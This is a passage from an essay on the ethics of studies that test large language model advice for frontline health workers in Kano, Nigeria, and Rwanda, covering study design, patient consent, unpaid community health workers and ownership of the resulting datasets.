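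Better models reduce this problem but don't remove it. At Penda, most red alerts were sound, and officers erred more often by ignoring them than by following them. Models have improved greatly since o1-mini, so a similar study today would probably find fewer bad suggestions. But as errors become rarer, health workers who have learned to trust a tool may be even less likely to notice them.

### What the design protects and what it costs

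A major strength of the Kano design is that a bad AI suggestion could not hurt anyone. The study also gave patients at the community clinic, about half the total, a physician's consultation that they would not normally have had in person. Patients at the full-service clinic would have seen a physician anyway, so for them the study mostly added a consultation with someone who was not allowed to tell them anything. Some of them were quite ill, and physicians rated a third of all patients in the study as seriously ill. The study was meant to exclude emergency and trauma cases, although the exclusions are worded backwards in the ClinicalTrials.gov record.

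The design also took a lot of physicians' time. Besides treating each patient, the physician had to review extra test results, read two more plans and complete a detailed survey about the harm in each. Grand Challenges' *A Large Language Model (LLM) Tool to Support Frontline Health Workers*, a summary of the grant behind the project, lists freeing highly skilled staff for other tasks among the hoped-for benefits. Two clinics could spare the time for four months, but few public clinics could, and clinics without a doctor could not run such a study.

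The main limitation is that the study kept the advice out of care, so it cannot show whether the advice improves health. Physicians could only estimate what would have happened if it had been used. Anja Sautmann, one of the researchers, listed further caveats in a September 2025 presentation: the study took place outside malaria season, EHA's extension workers are better trained than average, and they knew their plans would not be used, so they faced no pressure from patients who wanted a particular drug and had no reason to prescribe more to bring in revenue.

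The choice of patients also limits the results. In 77% of visits, the worker said they would have referred the patient to a physician outside the study. A better plan from the worker would matter much less for those patients than for the ones the worker would have treated alone. The analysis plan in the AEA RCT Registry included a separate comparison that excluded patients the physician thought should be referred, but the working paper does not report it.

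In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. Results from one older model at two private clinics in the dry season are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They do justify not giving this version of the tool to health workers who treat patients alone.

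### What care does a study owe its participants?

A trial of a better version would have to let the advice reach patients and include a comparison group. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about what care such a group is owed.

In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that a long course of the drug zidovudine cut transmission of HIV from mother to child by about two-thirds. Most poor countries could not afford it, so researchers there tested shorter courses, and most of these trials gave some women a placebo. In 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this was unethical because researchers were withholding a treatment they knew worked. The heads of the US agencies that funded many of the trials replied that the women would otherwise have received no treatment, and that comparing the short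 course with a placebo was the fastest way to learn whether it was better than nothing. A trial in Thailand soon showed that a short course halved transmission.

The disagreement is about whether researchers' duty depends on the care participants would get without the study or on the treatments known to work. Accepting the local standard can let a sponsor benefit from a country's poverty by running a trial that it could not run at home. But requiring the best care in the world may prevent researchers from testing whether something affordable improves on what poor patients actually receive. The Declaration of Helsinki generally requires testing against the best proven treatment, though it allows exceptions for sound scientific reasons if participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm.

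Patients who see an extension worker would get better treatment from a physician. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which sending one more physician to a public clinic in Nigeria improved both the quality of care and patients' outcomes. The Kano study met even the stricter standard because it gave every participant a physician. It could do so only because it was not designed to measure how patients fare when an extension worker treats them with or without AI.

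A trial to answer that question would compare extension workers with and without the tool, and most of the patients would not see a physician. This seems acceptable in clinics that would have no physician anyway, if the trial doesn't draw staff away from other clinics and pays for a reliable way to refer very sick patients. The comparison group would then be no worse off than before. The group with the tool would face a new risk, so researchers should first have evidence from a design like Kano's that the advice is more likely to help than to harm. The Kano results did not provide that evidence.

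### Two committees, and what happened in Kano in 1996

Ethics committees at Yale University and in Kano State approved the study. The AEA RCT Registry dates Kano's approval to 17 October 2024 and Yale's to 23 January 2025, a week before the first patient took part. Yale's reference number includes the letters MOD, so the January date may be for an amendment to an earlier approval.

Yale's committee has authority over an American investigator and can hold the project to the rules it would face in the United States. A committee in Kano is better placed to judge whether patients will understand the explanation and feel able to refuse a private clinic that is treating them. Both committees could still miss a practical detail, such as the follow-up of abnormal tests, if each assumes that the other has dealt with it.

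Researchers have particular reason to take care in Kano. During a severe meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American drug company Pfizer enrolled about 200 sick children at the city's infectious diseases hospital. Half received trovafloxacin, an experimental antibiotic, and half received ceftriaxone, an established one. Five children given trovafloxacin died, as did six given ceftriaxone, and others survived with disabilities. Meningitis often kills or disables, so these figures alone do not show that the new drug did harm. Critics accused Pfizer of giving too low a dose of ceftriaxone, which would have made its own drug look better. Pfizer maintained that the dose was adequate.

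The two sides disputed consent just as bitterly. Pfizer said that local nurses had explained the study and that parents had agreed orally. Families said nobody had told them that the drug was experimental, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering a proven treatment free at the same hospital. Pfizer had a letter of ethical approval from Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital, but the hospital had no ethics committee at the time, and the lead Nigerian investigator later acknowledged that the letter had been backdated. A Nigerian government panel concluded that the trial was illegal.

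Kano State and the federal government sued Pfizer in 2007. The company settled with the state in 2009 for US$75 million without admitting wrongdoing. The money included up to US$35 million for participants and their families and US$30 million for health projects in Kano. The first four families received their payments in 2011, 15 years after the trial. Kano had earlier suspended polio vaccination for almost a year from 2003, partly because of rumours that the vaccine was harmful, and some opponents cited the Pfizer trial as a reason for suspicion.

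Nigeria set up a National Health Research Ethics Committee in the mid-2000s and issued a national code in 2007, which requires a registered committee to approve health research before it begins. The National Health Act of 2014 gave the national committee a firmer legal basis. The Kano AI study had safeguards that the Pfizer trial lacked, including approval from a working local committee and public registration. The academic reviewers came from two institutions, one of which was Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital. Still, in a city with this history, an unexpected request for blood at the end of a visit could easily alarm people. Staff could have told patients at the start that they might be offered extra tests, without saying which ones.

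### Who controlled the money

The World Bank and the Gates Foundation (through Grand Challenges) funded the study, and Abaluck and colleagues list no funding from an AI company. The Grand Challenges grant went to Nirmal Ravi of EHA Clinics, which managed the budget directly. This gave a local organisation real control over the project, but it also meant that the company managing the budget enrolled the patients, employed the staff and had one of its own people as an investigator.

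The extension workers were research subjects too. Abaluck and colleagues do not say whether they asked the workers for consent or whether EHA's managers could see an individual worker's results.

The working paper, the AEA registry entry and the analysis plan also do not state what anyone was paid. Extension workers answered survey questions after every patient. Physicians often did their reviews in the evening, which could have meant unpaid overtime or extra income. Patients spent time on a second consultation and sometimes gave blood. EHA is a private provider, so it also matters whether participants paid their usual fees. If the study covered those fees, a free visit to a physician may have been the main reason some people agreed to join.

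## Rwanda: who was paid to build a test of medical AI

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of medical AI in Rwanda and includes the rates of pay, which the Kano researchers did not publish for their own study. Nurses, linguists and doctors received a fee for each question they handled, but the 101 community health workers who supplied the questions received nothing for their time. No model's advice reached a patient during the study, so most of the ethical questions it raises are about the people who did the work.

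### From village cases to a test

Rwanda has about 58,000 community health workers, usually four to a village. They test for and treat malaria, advise pregnant women, support tuberculosis patients and refer people to health centres. Hezagira, Gashema and colleagues interviewed 46 of them for *Three decades of community health workers in primary healthcare delivery in Rwanda* (2025), and 72% of those interviewed had no schooling beyond primary level. Yet in one part of eastern Rwanda, community health workers provided up to 82% of malaria treatments over six months, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Tours Rwamagana Projects Expanding Access to Healthcare* (2026).

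Developers often test medical LLMs on exam questions, which are a poor guide to what such workers would ask. So in December 2024, Rutunda and colleagues trained 101 workers from four districts in one-day workshops. The workers learned to describe a patient's condition and history, explain what they had considered and done, and end with a question for a clinician. Over three weeks, each aimed to record at least 60 questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, using a phone app made by Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company.

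They recorded 7,143 questions, or about 71 each. Six nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, badly structured or too incomplete to answer, which left 5,609. Linguists corrected the transcripts and the English translations. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then wrote the kind of answer a worker might get from an advice line, and five LLMs answered the same questions.

Six senior doctors graded the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, likely harm and fit with local conditions. The results cover 506 questions, because the doctors could not settle their disagreements about the other 18.

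### What the scores mean

Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 4.49 and 4.48. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, and the weakest model also outscored the clinicians. Four of the models could also work in Kinyarwanda, where they scored about 0.15 points lower than in English but still outscored the clinicians. An answer from a model cost less than half a US cent.

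Much of the difference seems to come from how much the clinicians wrote. The general practitioners averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important, and Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators appeared to favour the models' fuller, more structured answers. In one published example, a 52-year-old woman was in distress during commemorations of the 1994 genocide. The clinician replied in a single paragraph that she might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini-2 offered breathing exercises, advice on listening, a reminder to check whether she had enough to eat and a list of places that might help, all organised under headings. A worker with time to read Gemini-2's answer could do more with it than with the clinician's.

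The fees may have encouraged short answers. The clinicians wrote an average of 271 answers each at a fixed rate per answer, so those who spent longer on each one earned less per hour. A salaried doctor on a real advice line might take more care. Rutunda and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, though they note that the fees probably overstate what clinicians' advice would normally cost.

Rutunda and colleagues do point out other limits. Each exchange consisted of one question and one answer, whereas a clinician on the phone could ask for a missing detail. The study also did not test whether workers would follow the advice or whether patients would benefit. The researchers say that field studies are under way, including one in which Rwandan workers record their patients. The extension workers in Kano followed unhelpful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones, so a good answer may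 not lead to good care. The Rwandan results are strong evidence that the models wrote fuller answers than clinicians working for a flat fee, but much weaker evidence that the models would help patients.

Checking the models' answers would also cost far more than producing them. If some 60,000 workers each asked one question every working day, paying doctors a tenth of the evaluators' rate to check the answers would still cost over US$13 million a year. Rutunda and colleagues conclude that monitoring will have to be automated.

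### Who earned what

| Task | People | Fee per question | Estimated average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded the questions | 101 community health workers | None | None |
| Screened and sorted them | 6 nurses | US$0.48 | US$570 |
| Checked transcripts and translations | 8 linguists | US$1.13 | US$790 |
| Wrote answers | 6 senior nurses | US$3.80 | US$1,030 |
| Wrote answers | 14 general practitioners | US$5.43 | US$1,470 |
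| Graded answers | 6 senior doctors | US$9.17 | US$2,400 |

The fee figures are from Rutunda and colleagues. Earnings are estimated as if people doing the same task shared it equally and each evaluator was paid for all 262 questions assigned to their group. On those assumptions, the project paid about US$51,000 in fees. Paying the community health workers the nurses' rate of US$0.48 for each of their 7,143 recordings would have cost about US$3,400, or US$34 per worker, raising the total by about 7%.

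Even that rate might have been low. A nurse listened to a recording, judged its quality and chose a category for it, whereas a community health worker had to think of a case, put the details in the required order, find a quiet place and record it. If this took ten minutes, 71 questions and an eight-hour workshop add up to about 20 hours, and US$34 is US$1.70 an hour. Rutunda and colleagues themselves list low-paid data work in poorer countries among the downsides of AI, citing a *Time* report about Kenyans who earned less than US$2 an hour for work on ChatGPT.

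Doctors have years of training and can earn more elsewhere, so few would have accepted US$0.48 per answer. These are good reasons to pay them more than community health workers, but they don't explain why the project paid community health workers nothing. The most likely explanation is that community health workers were used to working without a salary and would agree to do so again.

The project covered the workers' travel to the workshops and provided smartphones. Rutunda and colleagues do not say whether the workers kept the phones or only used them for the job. The phones were probably worth more than US$34, so if the workers kept them, they were better rewarded than the fees suggest. The article's statement that workers "were not paid directly for their time" also leaves open the possibility of indirect payment.

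### How an exemption removes the question of pay

Rwanda's National Ethics Committee deemed the study exempt from review. A committee at PATH, which later sponsored the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, decided that the study was not human subjects research requiring an ethics committee's approval. The article does not explain either decision. Both committees probably thought that the researchers were studying software and that everyone else involved was helping with the research.

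WHO's test for data workers depends on whom the resulting knowledge is about, and its result here is less clear. The clinicians who wrote the answers look like research subjects, since senior doctors graded their work and the main finding is that the clinicians did worse than the models. The community health workers were closer to data workers, although the article also reports how clinicians rated the clarity and completeness of the workers' questions.

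The privacy of the patients in the questions also deserved attention. The article describes the workers' submissions both as real questions and as representative cases, so it is unclear how closely each one followed an actual patient. The published example gives a woman's age, her weight of 38 kilograms and her behaviour at a commemoration. If she is real, her neighbours could recognise her from these details. CIOMS warns that people may be identifiable when research takes place in a narrow setting, and a Rwandan village is such a setting. A committee reviewing the study could have asked the workers to change such details before recording, especially since the 524 sampled questions are now public.

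In a reviewed study, pay would have come up routinely. CIOMS requires a local ethics committee to approve what participants receive, and researchers to disclose the terms when they seek consent. Under a typical procedure, UTHealth Houston's *Payments to Research Subjects* (2016), researchers answer questions about payment in their application and state the amount and schedule in the consent form, and reviewers check both. When a committee exempts a study, nobody has to fill in the part of the form about payment.

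This matters more because the workers were volunteers, not employees. They had no employment contract specifying their pay, and the exemption meant they also lacked the protection that participants in reviewed research receive. The nurses and doctors were exempt from review too, but they could presumably turn down a fee they thought too small.

A full review might still have left the workers unpaid, because ethics committees usually look for payments that are too high. According to *SACHRP approves participant payment guidelines*, a committee that advises the US government on research ethics is concerned about payment when it seems likely to stop people from thinking properly about a study's risks, but has no such concern about reimbursing expenses. A reviewer who considered only this danger could conclude that the safest plan was to cover travel and pay nothing else. The CIOMS guidelines,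 however, require compensation for participants' time as well as their costs.

As a simpler check, funders and journals could ask every AI project to report who did what work and at what rate of pay, whether or not an ethics committee reviewed the project. Rutunda and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these details, apparently without being required to. If the Gates Foundation, which paid for the study, had asked for the same table in the grant application, someone would probably have noticed that one group had no pay listed.

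### Chosen by the head of the programme

The researchers recruited the community health workers on the recommendation of Emery Hezagira, who heads the national community health programme. Hezagira also co-wrote the article. The full dataset now belongs to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the government agency that runs the programme.

This was a practical way to recruit. The head of the programme knows which districts can take on extra work, and a foreign-funded project that bypassed the ministry would have raised other objections. But a village volunteer may find it hard to refuse a request from the top of the programme. CIOMS worries about subordinates for this reason, whatever the superior intends. Rutunda and colleagues write that participation was voluntary, and workers recorded more questions on average than the target. They could have done so out of enthusiasm, a sense of duty or a wish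 to make a good impression.

Recruiting this way could also affect the results. If the programme recommended its most capable workers, their questions were probably clearer and more complete than an average worker's, so the models might do worse with questions from average workers.

The project could have asked for the names of 300 suitable workers and had someone outside the programme invite them at random until 101 agreed. Nobody in the ministry would then have known who had declined. Offering a fee would also have made the workers' agreement more informative, because people who accept paid work they are free to refuse probably think the terms are reasonable.

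### Wage, reimbursement or thanks

If payment is a wage, the amount should depend on the time and skill the work takes. *WHO guideline on health policy and system support to optimize community health worker programmes* (2018) takes this view of routine work and recommends paying practising community health workers according to the demands of the job, their hours, training and role. The guideline group voted 18 to 1 to make this a strong recommendation, even though it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

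That is unusual for a health guideline, but defensible. Studies can test whether paid workers stay longer or visit more homes, and the group found some support for paying them. Whether people who do essential work deserve an income from it is a moral question that such studies can't answer. The group relied partly on labour rights and on the fact that most community health workers are women, so leaving them unpaid adds to inequality between the sexes. Women made up 65% of the workers Hezagira and colleagues interviewed.

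If payment is only reimbursement, its purpose is to ensure that nobody loses money by helping. Rutunda and colleagues mostly met this standard by paying for travel and supplying phones. WHO says that even true volunteers should have their expenses covered. But someone who spends 20 hours on a project and is reimbursed for the bus fare has still given up 20 hours of farming, paid work or rest.

CIOMS asks researchers to cover costs and time, using the local minimum hourly wage as a reference for time. This is not much help in Rwanda, where the legal minimum at the time of the study was 100 francs a day, or about seven US cents, set decades earlier. A committee would have needed a more realistic comparison, such as the going rate for casual farm work or the fee the project paid its nurses.

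Payment can also be a token of thanks that isn't meant to match the value of the work. The Global Health Network's *Participant payment and renumeration* (2025) accepts small gifts such as soap or food in place of money, and advises giving them to everyone, including people who do not finish the study. A phone that workers could keep would have been a generous gift by this standard. But gifts are better suited to someone answering a half-hour questionnaire than to a project that sets a target of 60 items, trains people in a required format and has nurses reject work that falls short.

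The best argument against paying these workers a wage is that they chose to volunteer. Several told Hezagira and colleagues that their neighbours' trust mattered most to them, and one described the role as a way to help the community rather than a career. WHO also does not want to rule out people who willingly give a few hours a month and earn their living some other way.

However, the interviews are weak evidence that workers don't mind going unpaid. Health centres helped to arrange them, and each lasted only 15 to 20 minutes. Hezagira and colleagues write that they had no supervisory role over the people they interviewed. That may be true of day-to-day supervision, but the first author runs the national programme. Even so, several workers mentioned money as a motivation. President Paul Kagame has also acknowledged the problem. In a June 2024 speech, reported in The New Times' *Kagame mulls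 remuneration of community health workers*, he said that many work without a salary, that others receive small amounts, and that the government would look for ways to pay them. He blamed limited public resources. That reason is harder to give for a project with a foreign grant and about US$51,000 for other people's fees.

### Too much or too little

Undue inducement means an offer so attractive that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. CIOMS asks committees to consider whether the average participant would join against their better judgement because of the money, and says that payment for low-risk research should not raise this concern. The UK's Health Research Authority similarly says in *Payments and Incentives in Research* that paying a competent adult is not an undue inducement if that person might reasonably accept the study's risks for nothing. The workers risked little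 by recording questions, beyond some embarrassment over a poor question, so US$34 would not have been an undue inducement.

The Global Health Network adds that a sum acceptable for one group may be an undue inducement for another. This is a good reason to ask local people what amount would be fair, but not to pay nothing, because an unpaid day is harder on a poor family than on a rich one.

Paying per recording can still spoil the data. A worker who earned US$0.48 for each one might invent a patient or turn one case into three, and the nurses would not catch every example. A flat fee for the workshop and a set number of hours would avoid most of this, because workers would have no reason to pad their submissions. If someone stopped early, the project could follow the CIOMS rule and pay them for the share they had completed. CIOMS also forbids researchers from holding back most of the money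 until the end to keep unwilling people in a study.

Exploitation is the opposite problem. Roughly, it means benefiting from someone's weak position by giving them less than a fair share of what their contribution makes possible. People can consent to an exploitative arrangement and even gain from it, so the workers' agreement does not rule it out. The workers had little bargaining power and already did a great deal of unpaid work, and the project depended entirely on their knowledge. But it asked for only about 20 hours, covered their expenses and gave the dataset to their own government. Exploitation therefore seems too strong a word. Still, if the workers could not keep the phones, the project treated them unfairly, because it could have paid them at little cost and did pay everyone who later worked on their questions.

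### Allowances and public duties

A more serious objection to paying is that the money could draw workers away from their patients. Health staff in poor countries often receive allowances for attending workshops or helping with donors' projects. When these allowances are large compared with ordinary pay, staff have a reason to favour the projects and managers to give places to their friends.

A fee of US$34 could have had some of this effect. Zimbabwe recently raised its village health workers' monthly allowance from US$14 to US$35, according to *Govt Takes Over Village Health Workers' Salaries* (allAfrica, 2026). *How Kenya and Burundi Turned Health Volunteers Into Data Workers* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that volunteers in Isiolo County, northern Kenya, had contracts for about US$17 a month plus bonuses of up to US$8. By those standards, the fee for three weeks of part-time work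 would be worth one or two months' allowance.

Studies of routine pay suggest that the form of payment matters as much as the amount. WHO found in its review that community health workers who earned money for particular tasks sometimes neglected others, especially if they had no basic pay. It therefore advises against paying them wholly or mainly by performance. In Uganda, Okech, Gitau and colleagues (2025) compared different mixtures of stipend and performance pay. Workers who earned 70% of their pay through performance provided more services than those on a stipend alone, but were more stressed and more likely to leave. Okech and colleagues favour a stipend with a moderate amount of performance pay. These studies concern workers' regular duties, so they are only indirect evidence about a three-week project, but they support paying a flat fee for time rather than a fee for each recording.

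Leaving the work unpaid doesn't prevent the distraction either. Workers still had to take the hours they spent recording questions from household visits, their farms or their families. With a fee, whoever plans the project can at least see how much time it takes. If the health ministry had seen a bill for 2,000 hours of its volunteers' time, it might have considered whether the dataset was worth it.

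Volunteers in Isiolo spent about three days a week producing data, including the household visits it required. Dodworth and Falisse, whose research King's Global Affairs summarises, found none who had received the full pay they were due. Supervisors appealed to religious and communal duty to get more from the volunteers and to head off complaints about missing stipends. Most volunteers still welcomed the scheme, because it brought more regular money than before and some recognition. Dodworth and Falisse conclude that producing this data is labour, whatever governments call it, and they hold the state more responsible for it than they do technology companies. The state may also be more responsible in Rwanda, where the government's programme supplied the volunteers and received the dataset.

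### Paying the worker or the cooperative

Rwanda's community health workers receive no salary, but the government already pays their cooperatives for the workers' performance. One worker with 28 years' experience told Hezagira and colleagues that the worker's cooperative gave 30% of this money to members' households and invested the rest. It had moved into coffee farming and owned a building worth 500 million francs, or about US$345,000.

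An AI project could pay its fees into the cooperatives too. Everyone in the area would then gain something, including colleagues who covered for those recording questions, and people would be less likely to resent the few the programme had picked. This would also fit national policy, making the project easier for a ministry to approve.

The drawback is that the people who did the work might receive little of the money. Under the 30% split, a worker would get about US$10 of the US$34, and less if the cooperative divided that share among all its members. Not every cooperative does as well as the one that owns the building. CHW Central, an educational non-profit, says one lesson of Rwanda's programme is that relying heavily on cooperatives is not enough for financial stability.

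Paying the health centre would make more sense for salaried staff. If nurses label data during working hours, the centre loses their time and could use the money to hire a replacement. Rwanda's community health workers are not on a health centre's payroll, so money paid to the centre would probably not reach them. Paying an institution also gives its managers a reason to press people to take part.

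The fairest arrangement for a project like this one would probably be to pay each worker directly for their hours and make a smaller contribution to the cooperative. Somebody must also make sure that the money arrives. In Uganda, a deputy speaker told parliament in October 2026 that community health extension workers in one district had not received their allowances (Karugaba, 2026, *MPs raise concern over low pay, arrears for community health workers*). About a week later, the health ministry launched new standards for recruiting and paying such workers (Musenze, 2026, *Govt sets age limits, minimum pay for community health workers and VHTs*). The standards will not help the unpaid workers unless the ministry also clears the arrears.

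### Who benefits from the dataset later

The Rwandan questions will remain useful long after they were recorded. Researchers must apply for access to all but a public sample of the dataset, and Rwandan stakeholders decide whether the applicant offers a "fair value exchange". Rutunda and colleagues designed this arrangement so that the people who produced the data would benefit from its use. It gives Rwanda more control than it would have if a foreign company owned the recordings. But the government will negotiate, and the article contains no promise that the workers will receive a share of what the government obtains.

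A fee per question, set in advance, could not reflect this later value, partly because AI can generate many new examples from a dataset. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a set of openly published medical models, provides an example. Clinicians had written short, deliberately tricky cases for an online platform called MOOVE. The researchers gave samples of these cases to an LLM, which wrote about 24,000 new ones in the same style for training other models. A clinician who wrote cases for MOOVE therefore contributed, in a small way, to every model trained on the results.

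More projects will need this kind of help. A Kenyan team has collected 5,107 clinical scenarios for a similar comparison, *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*. Miller (2025), in a survey updated in April 2026, counted 38 community health worker programmes that use AI, four of them in Rwanda. PATH's page *Large language models for health equity* has a step-by-step guide to creating such datasets, so other teams may copy PATH's methods, including how it pays people.

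*Deploying Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Community Health Workers* (Hodges, Crissman and colleagues, 2025) examines AI tools that community health workers use in Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria. The first of its four recommendations is to support these workers through professional status, compensation and training. That recommendation covers people who use AI tools, but the case for paying people who help build and test them is at least as strong, because they may never get to use the result.

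The Rwandan government could still make up for some of what the project left out by asking companies that want the full dataset to pay into the cooperatives of the workers who recorded it. Academic researchers could have free access, and a company that trains a commercial product on the questions could pay much more than US$3,400.

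## Rwanda: community health workers who record their patients and ask their consent

In July 2025, community health workers in north-western Rwanda began recording their consultations so that researchers could compare their decisions with an LLM's. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, plan for 100 workers in Nyabihu and Musanze districts to record 800 visits. Rwanda's National Ethics Committee, which had exempted the earlier project by Rutunda and colleagues from review, approved this one in June 2025. Neither the worker nor the patient sees the model's advice, so a wrong answer cannot harm the patient. Consent is a harder problem, because the worker who asks for it is also treating the patient.

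### From the recording to the doctors' verdict

Workers in Nyabihu use a government phone app that takes them through a fixed set of questions, and workers in Musanze follow national guidelines on paper. Neither method works well for complaints the guidelines don't cover, which is the main reason for trying an LLM.

When a patient with a new complaint agrees to take part, the worker starts recording on the phone and conducts the visit as usual. The phone uploads the audio to a server in Kigali run by Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. An AI system built by a local company transcribes the Kinyarwanda speech and translates it into English. The researchers anonymise the transcript, remove the worker's own decision and enter the rest into OpenAI's GPT-4. The model generates a decision on whether to refer the patient to a health facility, a list of five possible diagnoses and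 a proposed plan.

Twelve Rwandan general practitioners, in four panels of three, read the transcripts and agree on whether each patient needed a referral. The researchers then compare the panel's decision with those of the health worker and the model. The panels judge each case again once they know how the patient was doing after five or 14 days.

The percentage of correct referral decisions could mislead on its own. If 80 of 100 patients can safely stay in the village, a worker who never refers anyone is right 80% of the time but misses all 20 who needed referral. Menon and colleagues therefore also plan to report sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral whom the worker or model would refer, and specificity, the share of the other patients whom the worker or model would treat locally.

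The main comparison still favours the model, because the doctors and the model have only the transcript, while the worker saw the patient. If a worker referred a child for looking limp and nobody mentioned the limpness aloud, the referral may seem like a mistake. Transcription errors could also favour the model, since they would mislead it and the doctors in the same way. The researchers check a fifth of the recordings and tolerate an error rate of just under 15%. The second judgement, which uses the patient's later condition, should correct some of this bias.

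The team does not appear to have published any results yet. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) gave September 2025 as the date for results, while the protocol gave December. PATH's Bilal Mateen hoped to have moved on to a larger trial by the end of that year. PATH's programme page lists only the protocol and the launch statement for this study. Studies often run late for ordinary reasons, but patients let researchers record them so that others could learn from the study, and people outside the team cannot do that until the results are published.

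### When the carer asks for consent

Before each recording, the worker explains the study, says that refusing will not affect care, and asks the patient to sign a form in Kinyarwanda. A parent or guardian signs for anyone under 18, and patients aged 12 to 17 must also agree.

Menon and colleagues say they follow the Declaration of Helsinki, which requires researchers to be particularly careful when a possible participant depends on them, and to have an independent person ask for consent instead. The rule clearly applies to doctors, but a villager may depend even more on a community health worker. Rwanda's community health workers managed 55% of malaria cases in 2022, up from 13% in 2015, according to Expertise France's *AI-CHW Rwanda*. Most villages have several such workers, but they often divide up the duties, and a villager who asks for a different one could offend a neighbour.

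Patients can feel pressure to consent even when nobody threatens them. A mother with a feverish baby may wonder whether the worker will come as quickly next time if she refuses, though most workers would surely treat her as well as anyone else. She has to decide before the consultation starts, so agreeing is the safe choice for her, whatever she thinks of being recorded.

People in this position may refuse without saying so. *Enhancing quality and integrity in biomedical research in Africa* describes "silent refusals", in which participants avoid a study's procedures. In Rwanda, a patient might sign and then say very little while the phone is recording, or be out when the worker returns on day 14. A patient with an embarrassing complaint might stay away from the worker until the study is over, a harm that the study's data would not show.

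In a study in Lesotho, people rarely refused when a health worker they knew asked for consent. *eConsent administered by Community Health Workers* (Gerber, Tahirsylaj and colleagues, 2024) describes research on diabetes and high blood pressure in which village health workers provided care, collected data and asked for consent. Only 67 of 16,430 people (0.4%) refused, compared with 3% in the Kenyan trial, where research assistants asked. The village chief and the head of the household had agreed before the worker approached each person, which must have made refusing harder.

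By June 2024, 189 of the people who had agreed had withdrawn, nearly three times as many as had refused at the start. Some probably withdrew for reasons that arose later, but others may have found it easier to leave quietly than to refuse at the door. The low refusal rate could also mean that people trusted the worker and wanted the care, which are good reasons to join.

Trust is also the best argument for letting the health worker ask for consent. As a neighbour, the worker knows who can read, which words people use for an illness and which relative the patient will want to consult. The patient can come back with a question a week later, when a research assistant from Kigali would have left. A stranger with a recorder might also frighten people into refusing a recording they would have accepted from someone they knew.

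Experience on the Kenyan coast supports this to some extent. Angwenyi, Kamuya and colleagues (2013), in *Working with Community Health Workers as 'Volunteers' in a Vaccine Trial*, report that researchers at first only told community health workers about the trial. On the community's advice, the workers later helped explain it and find participants, and people generally appreciated their help. But Angwenyi and colleagues also found friction between the workers and the trial's employed staff, partly over pay.

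Community health workers can explain a study badly even if their patients trust them. Most in Rwanda have only primary schooling, and they must explain an AI system and a distant server. *'Labouring' on the frontlines of global health research* reports that research fieldworkers in Africa and Asia often rushed through consent forms to meet recruitment targets, and sometimes did not understand the clinical ideas themselves. The pressure to recruit should be milder in Rwanda. Each worker needs only about ten recordings, and the researchers expect 7 to 15 consultations a week, so a worker can still record enough patients if several refuse.

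According to *Engaging and supporting Community Researchers in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, researchers in a few studies avoided the problem by not letting community researchers recruit anyone they knew. That rule would make this study impossible, since the workers treat their own neighbours.

A better solution would be to let the worker explain the study and then give patients a private way to withdraw. A research assistant could phone a day or two later, ask whether the patient still agreed to let the team keep the recording, and delete it if not. The worker would do the follow-up visits either way and never learn who had changed their mind. At five minutes each, 800 calls would take about 67 hours. Patients without their own phone would need a visit or another private arrangement, but the extra work would still be small for a study of this size.

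The same call could replace the questionnaire about being recorded. At present, the worker who made the recording asks the patient straight afterwards whether they were comfortable with it and whether it changed the conversation. Few people would complain to the worker's face. In Malawi, according to *Easier said than done!*, some families and health workers criticised care only "off the record". If nearly all patients in the Rwandan study say they were comfortable, their answers will therefore be weak evidence that they were.

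### What people understand when they sign

Many participants in African studies sign without understanding important parts of what they are agreeing to. Afolabi, Okebe and colleagues (2014), in *Informed consent comprehension in African research settings*, pooled earlier studies and found that 47% of participants understood randomisation and 48% understood what a placebo was. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to any one country.

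The Rwandan study should be easier to explain, because it has no random groups and no placebo. Patients mainly need to know that the recording is for research, that they can refuse or withdraw, and who will hear or read what they say. But researchers can't assume that patients will understand even these points. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia in which only 26% of participants understood that they were taking part in research, and 27% knew they could withdraw. In *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) estimated that 76% of participants worldwide knew they could withdraw. Rwandan patients would probably do better than the Ethiopian participants, who lived in an area of conflict and may have hoped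 for food aid.

The most dangerous misunderstanding in Rwanda would be for patients to think the recording is extra care. Researchers call this therapeutic misconception. *Rapid Ethical Appraisal* reports that in a genetic study of podoconiosis, a disease that causes swollen legs, most of the Ethiopians questioned thought researchers were screening them for treatment. In response, the researchers told participants that they had no connection with the charities that treated the disease. Rwandan health workers can't say anything similar, because they provide the care and also do the research.

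Doctors in Kigali receive the cases only after follow-up, which is far too late for a child with severe malaria. The protocol's main text also describes no way for a doctor who spots a dangerous mistake to reach the patient. A patient could easily assume that a doctor will listen to the recording and call if the worker has missed something, so workers should say plainly that nobody will use the recording to check the patient's treatment, and that the patient should seek help as usual if the illness gets worse.

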